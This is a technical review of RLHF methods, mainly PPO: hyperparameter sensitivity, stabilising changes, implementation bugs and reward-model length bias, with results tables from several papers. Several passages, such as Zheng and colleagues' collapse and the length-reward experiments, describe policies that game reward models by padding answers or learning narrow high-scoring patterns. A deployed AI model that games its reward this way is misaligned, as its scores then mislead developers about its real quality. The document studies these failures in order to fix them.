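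| Method | Summaries: win rate (%) | Characters | Helpfulness: win rate (%) | Characters | Harmlessness: win rate (%) | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65.87 ± 5.23 | 146 | 72.86 ± 1.84 | 185 | 82.19 ± 0.50 | 29 |
| RLOO | 80.23 ± 0.35 | 162 | 88.33 ± 0.25 | 379 | 84.59 ± 1.07 | 49 |
| Offline DPO | 67.17 ± 1.91 | 160 | 81.34 ± 0.91 | 275 | 77.91 ± 0.87 | 115 |
| Online DPO | 78.47 ± 1.46 | 207 | 89.77 ± 0.58 | 654 | 83.55 ± 0.66 | 45 |
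| DAR | 98.27 ± 0.55 | 250 | 92.67 ± 1.05 | 362 | 85.84 ± 0.36 | 51 |

PPO trailed RLOO by 14.4 points on summaries, 15.5 on helpfulness and 2.4 on harmlessness. The gap was widest on helpfulness, the task used for tuning, so poor transfer of the tuned settings to other tasks can't be the main explanation. Poor transfer may still have hurt PPO on summaries, where its scores varied most between seeds. The harmlessness results are weak evidence either way, because every online method scored between 82% and 86%.

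Seed noise doesn't explain the two large gaps. If the ± figures are standard deviations, PPO's average on summaries has a standard error of about 3 points, far less than the gap. Each run also saved 15 to 20 checkpoints, and picking the best one tends to overstate the performance of a method whose results vary widely.

So PPO did do badly in this experiment. Whether it did badly because of its sensitivity to settings is a separate matter.

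### What the search leaves open

The paper reports the winning pair but no results for the other 15. A penalty of 5 might have worked as well as 10, or it might have ruined the policy. If seeds varied as much during the search as in the final helpfulness runs, 16 equally good settings with one run each would differ by about 6.5 points from best to worst. If they varied as much as in the summarization runs, the gap would be about 18 points. The team may well have seen larger differences, but readers cannot check this.

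The paper includes results for DAR with the total strength of its two KL restraints set between 0.01 and 0.1. Only 0.1 gave clearly worse results, although the lower values needed a suitable limit on the answer weights. The paper has no matching plot for PPO, so its results don't establish that PPO is more sensitive than DAR.

The comparison with RLOO is uneven too. For RLOO, He and colleagues list a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, a β of 0.03 and four answers per prompt, but they don't mention a search or a missing-EOS penalty. PPO therefore seems to have received more tuning and still performed worse, which counts against it. But the search covered only two of PPO's settings, and they don't report trying other values of β, the clip range or the number of passes.

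The number of passes PPO makes over each batch may matter a lot. Every batch had 512 answers, split into four mini-batches of 128. If each of PPO's four passes went through all four mini-batches, PPO took 16 gradient steps per batch, against four for RLOO. Multiplying steps by learning rate would then give PPO 12 times as much possible movement per batch as RLOO, and 2.8 times as much even at the lowest rate in the search. If so, the search never tried PPO with as little possible movement per batch as RLOO, and a run with a single pass would have been useful.

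The team attributes part of the sensitivity to the need for a missing-EOS penalty. The choice of 10 fits the judge's scale because, if the program subtracts the penalty, 10 is the smallest of the four values that puts every truncated answer below every finished one. But the paper reports no PPO run without a penalty, so it doesn't show that one was necessary. If RLOO really had none, it still performed well. Its helpful answers averaged 379 characters, or about 95 tokens at four characters per token, well below the cap of 256.

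A penalty tuned on helpfulness may also fit the harmlessness scores badly. The printed judging prompt for that task gives 10 to the most harmful answer, so the program presumably reverses the scale before training. If it negated the scores, finished answers would score between −10 and −1. Subtracting 10 from a truncated answer's score would still rank it below every finished answer, but replacing its score with −10 would only tie it with the worst finished answer.

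### Longer answers or shorter ones?

He and colleagues also say that PPO showed an implicit bias towards longer responses that resembled the reference answers. Their own table appears to contradict this, since PPO's best checkpoints produced the shortest answers of any method on all three tasks. On harmlessness, the answer length was 29 characters, barely enough for a one-line refusal.

The choice of checkpoint may explain this. If PPO's answers grew longer and worse during training, the best checkpoint would come from early in the run, when answers were still short, and the table would not show the length bias. The remark may also describe other settings from the search, such as runs with a penalty of 5. Or the chosen penalty may have led the policy to stop early, because truncated answers lost so much reward. These explanations are guesses, but plots of answer length and the share of truncated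 answers at each checkpoint would help to choose between them.

The short answers may also account for some of PPO's poor win rates. A helpful reply of 185 characters can hold about half as much information as RLOO's average reply, and an AI judge may favour longer text simply because it is longer. A developer who saw only the win rate might blame the learning rate for a problem with when the model stops generating.

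### Two sweeps with published results

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, because it lists the outcome of every PPO and GRPO run in two sweeps. One sweep trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, and the other trained Zephyr-7B to respond safely to prompts designed to draw out harmful text.

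The team wanted to know the most reward a policy can gain for a given KL divergence from its starting model. They could estimate this limit without training by sampling up to 10,000 answers per prompt from the starting model and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$, as the ideal policy under a KL penalty would. The table gives the largest gain in reward-model score that each run reached within a fixed range of KL divergence.

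| Task and method | Runs | Lowest gain | Median gain | Highest gain | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, PPO | 13 | 0.918 | 1.698 | 2.084 | 2.764 |
| Safety, GRPO | 13 | 1.886 | 2.066 | 2.117 | 2.764 |
| Summaries, PPO | 15 | 0.011 | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.387 |
| Summaries, GRPO | 15 | 0.175 | 0.253 | 0.282 | 0.387 |

On safety, the best PPO run came within 2% of the best GRPO run, but the typical PPO run did much worse. Sensitivity to settings would produce this pattern. On summaries, even the best PPO run gained less than the median GRPO run.

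Best-of-N sampling, which generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, gained 2.722 on safety and 0.385 on summaries, so the limit was reachable.

β had the clearest effect of any single setting. On summaries, lowering it from 0.007 to 0.005, with every other listed setting unchanged, cut PPO's gain from 0.163 to 0.011. The only other runs with a β of 0.005 or less gained 0.012 and 0.022. Part of this drop may come from how the team measured gain. They counted only checkpoints with a KL divergence below 7.96, and a policy with a weak KL penalty could exceed that limit before it had learnt much. GRPO gained at least 0.175 as β ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, but β isn't directly comparable between the two methods because GRPO usually puts the KL penalty in the loss.

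The learning rate had no such consistent effect. Three pairs of PPO runs on the safety task differ only in their learning rate:

| Other settings | Gain at 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Gain at 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.05, temperature 1.0, one pass | 1.908 | 0.918 |
| β = 0.02, temperature 0.7, two passes | 1.698 | 1.411 |
| β = 0.01, temperature 0.7, two passes | 1.544 | 1.810 |

Tripling the learning rate halved the gain in one pair of runs and raised it in another. The best learning rate may depend on the other settings, or some of these differences may be due to chance, and one run per setting isn't enough to tell which.

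A few repeated entries give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. Two PPO runs on summaries with the same listed settings gained 0.147 and 0.157, a small difference compared with the full range of 0.011 to 0.214. Two GRPO runs on safety with the same listed settings gained 1.909 and 2.104, a difference that covers most of GRPO's range on that task. The runs in each pair may differ in some way the table doesn't show, but if they are true repeats, GRPO's settings hardly mattered on safety, while PPO's mattered a good deal on summaries.

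Differences between the PPO and GRPO sweeps would make PPO look more sensitive than it would in a matched test. On safety, the PPO runs used learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ and batches of 32, while the GRPO runs used 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ and batches of 256. On summaries, the PPO learning rates spanned a factor of 20 and the GRPO rates a factor of two. A wider search will usually produce some worse runs, and smaller batches give noisier updates.

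For their main comparison, Monteiro Paes and colleagues chose runs with high gains and smooth learning curves. On summaries, they set aside the two PPO runs with the highest gains, 0.214 and 0.212, because these were so noisy, and plotted one that gained 0.187. This doesn't affect the ranking, since all three are well below GRPO's best. But it hides how erratic the highest-scoring PPO runs were, which matters to developers because a gain recorded at the top of a brief spike is hard to use unless someone saves the policy at that moment.

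These figures come from the same reward models that PPO and GRPO trained against and don't measure the quality of the answers, so a high gain could include some over-optimisation. The published settings omit the missing-EOS penalty and the response cap, so the choice of penalty is untested here as well.

### Changes that made PPO steadier

PPO's sensitivity also depends on which version of it a team runs. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) aimed to make the method less fragile. They worked mainly with a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model and trained it on 20,000 helpfulness prompts and 8,000 harmlessness prompts.

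Their plain version of PPO failed in a way that the usual logs didn't show. The training loss settled and the reward rose, but human and GPT-4 judges did not find the answers better. The policy had learnt a narrow set of patterns that the reward model scored highly. Other measurements gave it away: answers grew longer, KL divergence rose and *perplexity* fell. (Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to the model, so a low value means that the policy was very sure of its formula.)

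The team then tested possible remedies one at a time:

- Dividing rewards by their running standard deviation made little difference.
- Normalising rewards and clipping them to a narrow range steadied training, but the warning signs kept rising slowly, so collapse may only have come later.
- Clipping advantages had a similar effect and was harder to tune.
- A token-level KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 kept training stable for much longer.
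- An entropy bonus could also work, but it depended heavily on its settings and the details of the code.

The result for the KL penalty differs from an earlier result from Anthropic, where a coefficient of 0.001 had no significant effect. The two findings are compatible if 0.001 was too small to matter. They also fit the 2026 summarisation sweep, in which PPO's gains nearly vanished at low values of β.

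Zheng and colleagues combined the most useful changes in a version they called PPO-max. It normalises and clips rewards, adds the KL penalty, limits the size of gradients and trains the value model before the policy starts to learn. It also mixes in ordinary language-model training to preserve general skills. PPO-max stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English harmlessness prompts, human judges preferred its answers to the SFT model's by 62% to 5%, and the rest were ties. On helpfulness prompts, they preferred its answers by 44% to 30%.

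This is good evidence that PPO can work with suitable constraints, but weaker evidence that it tolerates a wide range of settings under them. The team stopped many of the comparison runs early and acknowledged that it had aimed for stability more than final performance. Clipping rewards and penalising drift can reduce the damage from a poor learning rate without fully compensating for it.

A year later, Xu et al. reported in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) that PPO beat DPO on dialogue and programming tasks. They credited much of PPO's success to normalised advantages, large batches and a reference model that slowly follows the policy. He et al. cite that work as a successful implementation and suggest a moving reference model as one way to improve their own. Their poor results therefore come from one implementation, and other teams have had much better results with PPO.

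### Faults that look like sensitivity

A bug can make PPO appear to need very precise settings. It can also make every setting appear equally good, because the model isn't learning anything.

In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) found both kinds of fault. They trained five models of 70 to 410 million parameters on three collections of text, using the same settings throughout. Some versions of the software marked the adapter's weights as untrainable without warning. PPO still generated answers and computed a loss, but the policy never changed. A developer comparing learning rates with this fault would get much the same result at every rate.

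The fix was to merge the supervised fine-tuning adapter into the model's main weights and attach a new one for PPO. A developer can detect the fault by checking whether any weights have changed after the first few steps. A KL divergence that stays at zero is another sign.

The second fault involved 16-bit (bfloat16) arithmetic. In models with fewer than 200 million parameters, some probability ratios exceeded a million during the first steps, when they should have been close to 1. Haque and colleagues attribute this to the precision lost when the program subtracts two similar log probabilities.

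Rounding the final log probabilities can't by itself explain ratios of that size. Near a log probability of −6, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.03 apart, so rounding both values could shift the ratio by roughly 3%. For a ratio of a million, the two log probabilities must differ by 13.8. Larger errors must have built up inside the network, or the policy must really have changed. The team avoided the problem by running the whole PPO stage in 32-bit precision.

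Even small rounding errors can interfere with clipping. For a rare token with a log probability near −20, rounding could shift the ratio by up to 13%, more than half of a clip range of 0.2. Dropout, which Huang and colleagues switch off, also moves the ratio away from 1 before the first update. Lowering the learning rate wouldn't remove either error, because neither comes from the step size. If the ratios differ noticeably from 1 before the first update, the developer should look for these faults before tuning anything.

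The third problem was a collapse into incoherent text when the reward model gave extreme scores. Haque and colleagues limited whitened rewards to three standard deviations, skipped any mini-batch with an average ratio above 5, and restored the previous weights if an update produced invalid numbers. With all the repairs, all 15 combinations of model and text trained stably with shared settings, but PPO improved on the SFT model only where that model already produced fluent text and the reward model could distinguish good text from bad.

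The design choice to share weights between the policy and the value head, as in the PPO runs of He and colleagues, can also make it unclear where sensitivity comes from. When weights are shared, a larger missing-EOS penalty disturbs the policy through both the advantages and the value loss, and the two models can't have fully separate learning rates. Some of the sensitivity the team observed could therefore come from the shared weights. Repeating the search with a separate value model would test this.

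### Published settings

The table lists settings from four projects. For the two 2026 sweeps, it shows the plotted run on summaries and the run with the highest gain on safety. A dash means that the project's description of its PPO runs doesn't include that setting.

| Project | Model | Reward source | Learning rate | Missing-EOS penalty | β | Response cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Pythia, 1 to 6.9 billion | Reward model | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Score replaced with −1 | 0.05 | 53 tokens |
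| He and colleagues | Qwen2, 7 billion | AI judge, 1 to 10 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 0.05 | 64 or 256 tokens |
| Zheng and colleagues | OpenChineseLLaMA, 7 billion | Reward model | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | – | 0.05 | – |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues, summaries | Pythia, 1 billion | Reward model | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | – | 0.01 | – |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues, safety | Zephyr, 7 billion | Reward model | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | – | 0.02 | – |

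All the learning rates lie within a factor of six, but this doesn't show that PPO fails outside that range. Teams often start from one another's settings. The He team's final learning rate, β, clip range, number of passes and value-loss weight all match those that Huang and colleagues published a year earlier, and of these the He team searched only over the learning rate. The agreement may come as much from copying as from independent tests.

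The penalties are harder to compare, because the −1 penalty replaces a reward-model score while the penalty of 10 applies to a judge's ten-point scale. If a project reports neither a penalty nor a response cap (shown as dashes), another team can copy its learning rate exactly and still train with different incentives for ending a response.

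## Why do rewards make answers longer, and what stops it?

PPO often makes finished answers longer too, usually because of the reward model. People choose the longer of two answers slightly more often than the shorter one, so the reward model learns to reward length itself. PPO then raises the score by making answers longer.

### How a small preference grows

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) followed this chain in three settings. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to open questions. Stack contains StackExchange answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers and was given instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs" for the worse one.

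| Setting | Comparisons | Longer answer preferred | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 19,600 | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 100,000 | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 40,000 | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The last column compares eight answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't simply reflect that some questions need longer answers. On WebGPT, the longer answer won only 55.7% of comparisons, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely.

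Suppose a reward model can detect only which of two answers is longer. On WebGPT, its training loss would be lowest if it scored the longer answer 0.23 points higher, because σ(0.23) is about 0.557, the share of comparisons the longer answer wins. The ideal policy under a KL penalty weights answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, so at the team's β of 0.04, this difference multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 300. PPO would turn a 56-to-44 preference in the data into near certainty in the policy, because it maximises the score rather than matching the proportions in the data.

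The real reward models could read the whole answer, so they had other features to learn from. To find out why they relied on length, the team trained them for five passes over the data and tracked the gap between their scores for the two answers in each pair. For most pairs, the gap stayed near zero, so the models had learnt little from them. Where the gap was large, the longer answer usually scored higher. Even most of the models' confident mistakes came on pairs where they scored the longer answer higher but people had preferred the shorter one. Length seems to have been the easiest pattern to learn in data that was otherwise hard to predict.

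### When a longer answer is better

Length bias is the part of a longer answer's higher score that would remain if the extra words added nothing. A preference for longer answers is not always a bias. Someone who asks how to repair a tap may rightly prefer five clear steps to one vague sentence, and a good reward model should score the steps higher because of their content.

One could measure how much length alone affects the reward by comparing answers with the same content but different lengths, but ordinary preference data rarely includes such pairs. Fuller answers tend to be longer, so a reward model that scores content and one that scores length can fit many of the same comparisons. They differ mainly on padded answers, which PPO is likely to produce.

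The direction of the bias also depends on what people were asked to judge. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on judgments of harmlessness. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO didn't make answers longer. They find this unsurprising, since a short refusal is often harmless.

### Reward gains at matched length

In their main experiments, Singhal and colleagues trained adapters on 7-billion-parameter Llama models. PPO lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Reward-model scores rose in all three settings.

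The team then measured how much of the increase remained when they compared answers of similar length. They sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and calculated

$$\text{gain at matched length} = \sum_b w_b\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{SFT}}\big),$$

where $\bar r_b$ is a model's average score in length group $b$ and $w_b$ is the share of all answers in that group. Suppose short answers score 0 and long ones score 1, whichever model wrote them. If the SFT model writes long answers 20% of the time and the PPO model 90%, the average score rises by 0.7, but the gain at matched length is zero.

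| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in score | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at matched length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain at matched length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| The same share with a stronger KL penalty | 15% | 57% | 19% |

On WebGPT, the answers before and after PPO differed so much in length that few could be matched, so the 2% figure is fragile. The team repeated the comparison with β raised to 0.12, which kept the lengths closer together. Length still accounted for most of the gain, though the share it did not explain rose to 15%.

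Stack looks better partly because its SFT answers were already close to the 256-token limit and had little room to grow. An average of 257 tokens after PPO means that almost every answer reached the limit, and the team notes that the Stack policies tended to write without end. On WebGPT, the limit was 156 tokens during training and 256 during testing, so an average of 230 suggests that many answers hit the limit during training too. The team doesn't mention a missing-EOS penalty in its PPO settings, so some of the growth may have come from a weak incentive to stop as well as from the reward model's bias.

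### A reward for length alone

If most of the gain comes from length, a reward that measures only length should work nearly as well. Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

which is highest when an answer has exactly $L$ tokens. The target was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. They also tested a method that needs no training, which samples eight answers from the SFT model and keeps the longest.

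AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 automated judges built on OpenAI models, compared each method's answers with the SFT model's on 500 prompts. Each cell gives the win rate, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
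| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward's win rate was within two points of the reward model's in every setting. With 500 prompts, the standard error of each win rate is about 2 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

However, the judges did not always prefer longer answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest SFT answers were longer than those from PPO with the length reward but won less often. Removing the KL penalty on these two tasks also made answers longer but lowered the win rate. The team suggests that the penalty blocked the easiest ways to add length, such as repetition, so the policy learnt to write more descriptively.

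The length reward therefore improved answers in ways the judges noticed, even though it contained no information about quality. So a win rate of 58% or 63% is weak evidence that a reward model has learnt what people want. The WebGPT reward model was right on only 61.5% of comparisons, so these results don't show that all reward models are this poor.

### What happened when the team tried to stop it

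Singhal and colleagues first tried four changes to PPO:

- **A stronger KL penalty.** They raised β from 0.04 to 0.12. Higher values prevented the policy from learning.
- **Omitting long answers.** They removed answers more than 24 tokens above a target close to the SFT average, and replaced them with other answers from the batch.
- **A length penalty.** They added $(1 - \text{length}/N)\,\sigma$ to the score, where $N$ is the same target and $\sigma$ is the recent standard deviation of the scores. On WebGPT, with $N = 100$, each extra 100 tokens cost one standard deviation.
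- **Reward scaling.** They subtracted the recent average score and divided by the standard deviation.

They also tried three changes to the reward model's training data. *Balancing* removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. *Augmentation* added pairs in which the worse answer came from a different prompt, so the reward model's scores had to depend on whether an answer fitted its question. *Truncation* here means dropping part of the data based on an earlier reward model's confidence in each comparison; in the reported version, they kept the low-confidence half.

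The win rates below are against standard PPO, so 50% means equally good. "Failed" means the team reported no result. In the PPO rows, this was because the reward did not rise during training.

| Model or change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 42% (100) | 42% (203) | 37% (59) |
| Standard PPO | 50% (230) | 50% (257) | 50% (94) |
| Stronger KL penalty | 45% (120) | 45% (250) | 43% (97) |
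| Omitting long answers | 48% (127) | Failed | Failed |
| Length penalty | Failed | Failed | 44% (72) |
| Reward scaling | 49% (128) | 46% (249) | 41% (82) |
| Balanced data | Failed | 57% (148) | 44% (82) |
| Augmented data | 49% (139) | 58% (256) | 44% (112) |
| Truncated data | 44% (141) | 44% (244) | 50% (97) |

On WebGPT, three changes removed most of the extra length, cutting the average answer by 90 to 100 tokens with little or no loss in win rate. But no change to PPO worked in all three settings. The stronger KL penalty, for example, didn't shorten RLCD answers. Wherever training succeeded, answers stayed longer than the SFT model's. Omitting or penalising long answers often stopped the policy from learning at all, which suggests that it had few ways to raise its reward other than writing longer answers.

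Reward scaling may have worked partly by strengthening the KL penalty, since dividing the scores by a number above 1 has the same effect as raising β.

Balanced data gave both the best result and one of the clearest failures. On Stack, it reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO then produced shorter answers than the SFT model, and the judges preferred them to standard PPO's. On WebGPT, the correlation also disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, little better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so a reward model can still favour longer answers even after the data is balanced.

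Augmentation was the only data change that did not reduce the reward model's accuracy in any setting. It lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43, but answers on RLCD were longer than with standard PPO and won less often. Answers also grew longer in all three settings when DPO replaced the reward model.

### Better summaries at every length

Huang and colleagues report a more favourable result for PPO. Their PPO summaries were generally longer than the SFT model's, so they grouped the summaries by length relative to the human reference and calculated a win rate for each group. In the main plot, which shows one run with the 6.9-billion-parameter model, PPO beat the SFT model at every length.

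This is consistent with the WebGPT result because the two teams measured different things. Singhal and colleagues matched answers by length and compared reward-model scores, while Huang and colleagues compared a separate judge's decisions. The tasks also differed. The summaries had a tight length cap and a missing-EOS penalty, so PPO could gain much less reward by adding text. The larger summarisation reward models also usually agreed with the judge.

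PPO's win rate still rose with summary length. Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5, the judge, may have been biased toward longer summaries, or that longer summaries may have been better. Both may be true, since a 45-token summary can include facts that a 25-token one must leave out.

They also tested their optional reward whitening, which made summaries shorter and lowered the win rate. But at matched length, the policies trained with and without whitening performed about equally well. Shorter output therefore accounts for most or all of the lower win rate, and a developer who saw only the overall figure could easily conclude that whitening had made the writing worse. (This kind of whitening adds the mean back, which shifts every token's reward by the same amount and can act as a small charge per token.)

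### When the judge likes length

A judge that prefers longer answers can make a model seem better when its answers have only become longer. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and a PPO model's answer is longer than the SFT model's on 90% of prompts and shorter on the rest. The PPO model then wins $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 58\%$ of comparisons without any improvement in quality.

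The bias also counts against short answers. Removing padding may lower the win rate, and a policy with unusually short answers, like the PPO policy in the tests by He and colleagues, may look worse than it is.

Comparing answers of equal length reduces the effect of length on the comparison but introduces two problems. If a PPO-trained model usually writes long summaries, its short ones may come from easier posts, so a length group can contain different prompts for each model. Matching can also hide an improvement if the policy got better by including more useful facts. It is therefore best to report the overall win rate, the average length and the matched comparison together.

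If people chose longer answers in the preference data and the judge also favors them, the reward model, the policy and the test will all favor length. An independent judge helps only if its errors differ from the reward model's.

### ODIN's study of PPO settings

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) dealt with the judge's bias by comparing methods at every length. They trained Vicuna-7B on a public collection of human-rated conversations, varied the PPO settings over a large grid and asked GPT-4 to compare the resulting answers with Vicuna's on 300 prompts. For each method, they plotted the best score reached at each average length, a curve called a *Pareto front*. A method with a higher curve is better because it scores higher at the same average length.

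Several settings moved the curve or changed where a policy landed on it:

- A larger β prevented excessive growth in length but lowered the score and kept the policy closer to Vicuna. With reward clipping, β made little difference.
- A smaller clip range ε improved the curve by about 2.5 points without reward clipping. With reward clipping, the pattern was less clear.
- Collecting more answers before each round of updates made answers longer and lowered scores near Vicuna's length. With 32 answers per round and steps of 32, every step used fresh answers. With 256, 87.5% of the answers came from an older version of the policy.
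- Reward clipping helped at some thresholds but needed careful tuning.
- Subtracting a fixed charge for every token also improved the curve.

The result for older answers surprised the team, who had expected such answers to make reward hacking harder. It also shows that PPO's settings can affect length even when the reward model stays the same. The study tested several learning rates, but its main plots don't isolate their effect, so it doesn't show whether a lower rate would reduce length bias.

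Chen and colleagues found no simple rule for choosing these settings together. The best value for each depended on the others, and a combination that worked well with one reward model might not suit another.

### A reward model with two outputs

They therefore changed the reward model. ODIN's reward model has two output layers, or heads, one for quality and one for length. During training, the sum of the two outputs predicts which answer people preferred. Additional terms push the length head's score to follow length and the quality head's score not to:

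$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\Delta r_Q + \Delta r_L\big) + \big|\rho(r_Q, \text{length})\big| - \rho(r_L, \text{length}) + \big|W_Q W_L^{\top}\big|.$$

Here $\Delta r_Q$ and $\Delta r_L$ are the differences in quality score and length score between the chosen and rejected answers, and $\rho$ is the correlation within a batch, computed separately for chosen and rejected answers. The last term keeps the two heads' weights, $W_Q$ and $W_L$, at right angles so that they use different information. PPO then uses only the quality score.

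| Measure on held-out comparisons | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with length | 0.451 | −0.03 |
| Accuracy overall | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when people chose the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when people chose the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

ODIN nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length, and lost less than one point of accuracy. But when people preferred the shorter answer, ODIN still scored that answer higher less than half the time. This suggests that some length bias remains, since a reward model without it would have no obvious reason to do so much worse on these pairs than on others.

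ODIN calculates the correlation across answers to many prompts, which may explain the remaining gap. Suppose two answers to one question have 50 and 100 tokens and score 2 and 3, while two answers to a harder question have 150 and 200 tokens and score 1.5 and 2.5. The correlation between length and score across all four answers is zero, but the longer answer to each question scores one point higher, so PPO could still raise the reward by making answers longer.

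Even so, ODIN led to better policies. At about 210 tokens and above, its PPO curve was above the curve for ordinary PPO, although the ordinary runs had more tuning and could use reward clipping and length penalties. Eight students also compared answers from policies with similar average lengths and preferred ODIN's in every comparison the team tested. The study was small, with 60 prompts per group, but a preference for longer text is unlikely to explain the result because the average lengths were similar.

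### A separate model for the bias

Shen, Zheng and colleagues had earlier tried a similar separation with two models in *Loose lips sink ships* (2023). They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model alongside one with 560 million parameters. The small model had a higher learning rate and noisy input, which were meant to limit it mostly to simple patterns such as length. Reward training combined the two models' predictions, but PPO used only the large model's score.

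With an Alpaca policy on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, ordinary PPO raised the average length from 513 to 689 (probably characters, because the cap was 512 tokens), while the new method raised it to 586. In human evaluation, the new method had a 57.5% win rate against ordinary PPO, counting ties as half a win. The correlation between score and length fell only from 0.18 to 0.14, and the team acknowledges that its method reduces the bias but may not remove it.

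In a side experiment on Reddit summaries, removing the KL penalty from PPO raised average length from 51 to 220 and lowered the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 58% to 42%. Limiting how far the policy drifts from its starting model can therefore prevent much of the useless length, even if the reward model remains biased toward longer answers.

### Current reward models can err in both directions

These experiments used reward models from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since trained many newer ones to ignore length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether this training worked. Using school mathematics problems, they compared an incorrect solution with two correct ones, one concise (about 171 words) and one padded (about 477). A reward model without length bias should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct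 solution is concise or padded.

All five reward models failed the test. An older one, based on the DeBERTa language model, did no better than chance on solutions of normal length but often picked the correct solution when it was padded. Several newer models became more likely to choose the incorrect solution when the correct one was padded. It is reasonable for a reward model to lower a solution's score for 300 unnecessary words, but not by so much that an incorrect solution scores higher.

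The team then tried to remove the bias without retraining. They compared a reward model's internal activations for concise and padded solutions, found the direction that separated them and subtracted it before the model calculated its score. On general prompts with 64 candidate answers each, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

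Even the starting value of 0.10 is far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023. The prompts and policies differed, so the comparison is rough, but a gap that large suggests the simple preference for longer answers has weakened in leading reward models. Some reward models now favour shorter answers, so a developer can't assume that PPO will always make answers longer.

Length bias is still a problem, though. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) balances training data by length and adds a length penalty when training reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats length as one of several biases, along with extra paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text.

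### What a length penalty can cost

Removing one bias may also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted either 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, using four random seeds for each setting. Answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the length penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

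The team's explanation is that once the policy could no longer gain reward through length, training pushed it toward confident wording, which reward models also tend to score highly. A simpler effect may have contributed, since shorter answers leave less room for doubts, qualifications and intermediate steps. In tests by Fein and colleagues, the same reward model already gave padded solutions lower scores, so the penalty may have added unneeded pressure toward brevity.

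Testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers would not have revealed this, because the overconfident answers appeared only after training. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference learning and found too little reported evidence to show that any of them removed a bias without causing other harm. They recommend optimising at least two different policies against the corrected reward, then measuring length, confidence, agreement with the user and correctness.

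The direct measurements of AI judges above come mostly from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old, so they don't show how strongly a current judge favours length or whether some judges now overcorrect as reward models do. A developer can check by giving the judge pairs of answers with the same content at different lengths, and pairs in which only the shorter or only the longer answer is correct.

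## Does PPO's own arithmetic favour certain lengths?

Much of the growth in answer length during PPO is explained by reward models that favour longer answers. But length could also drift when the reward model gives long and short answers the same score on average. If the value model's predictions were exact and the loss counted every token equally, PPO would not systematically favour either. In practice, the value model's predictions contain errors, GAE weakens the final reward as it passes back through the answer, and many programs divide an answer's loss by its length.

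### How the final reward fades

With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, GAE multiplies the final surprise by $\lambda^n$ when it computes the advantage of a token $n$ steps earlier. This weight is about 0.5 at 13 steps, 0.08 at 50 and 0.000002 at 256. The weights across a whole answer add up to less than $1/(1-\lambda) = 20$, so even in an answer of 10,000 tokens, the final surprise has less total influence than it would if it applied at full weight to just 20 tokens.

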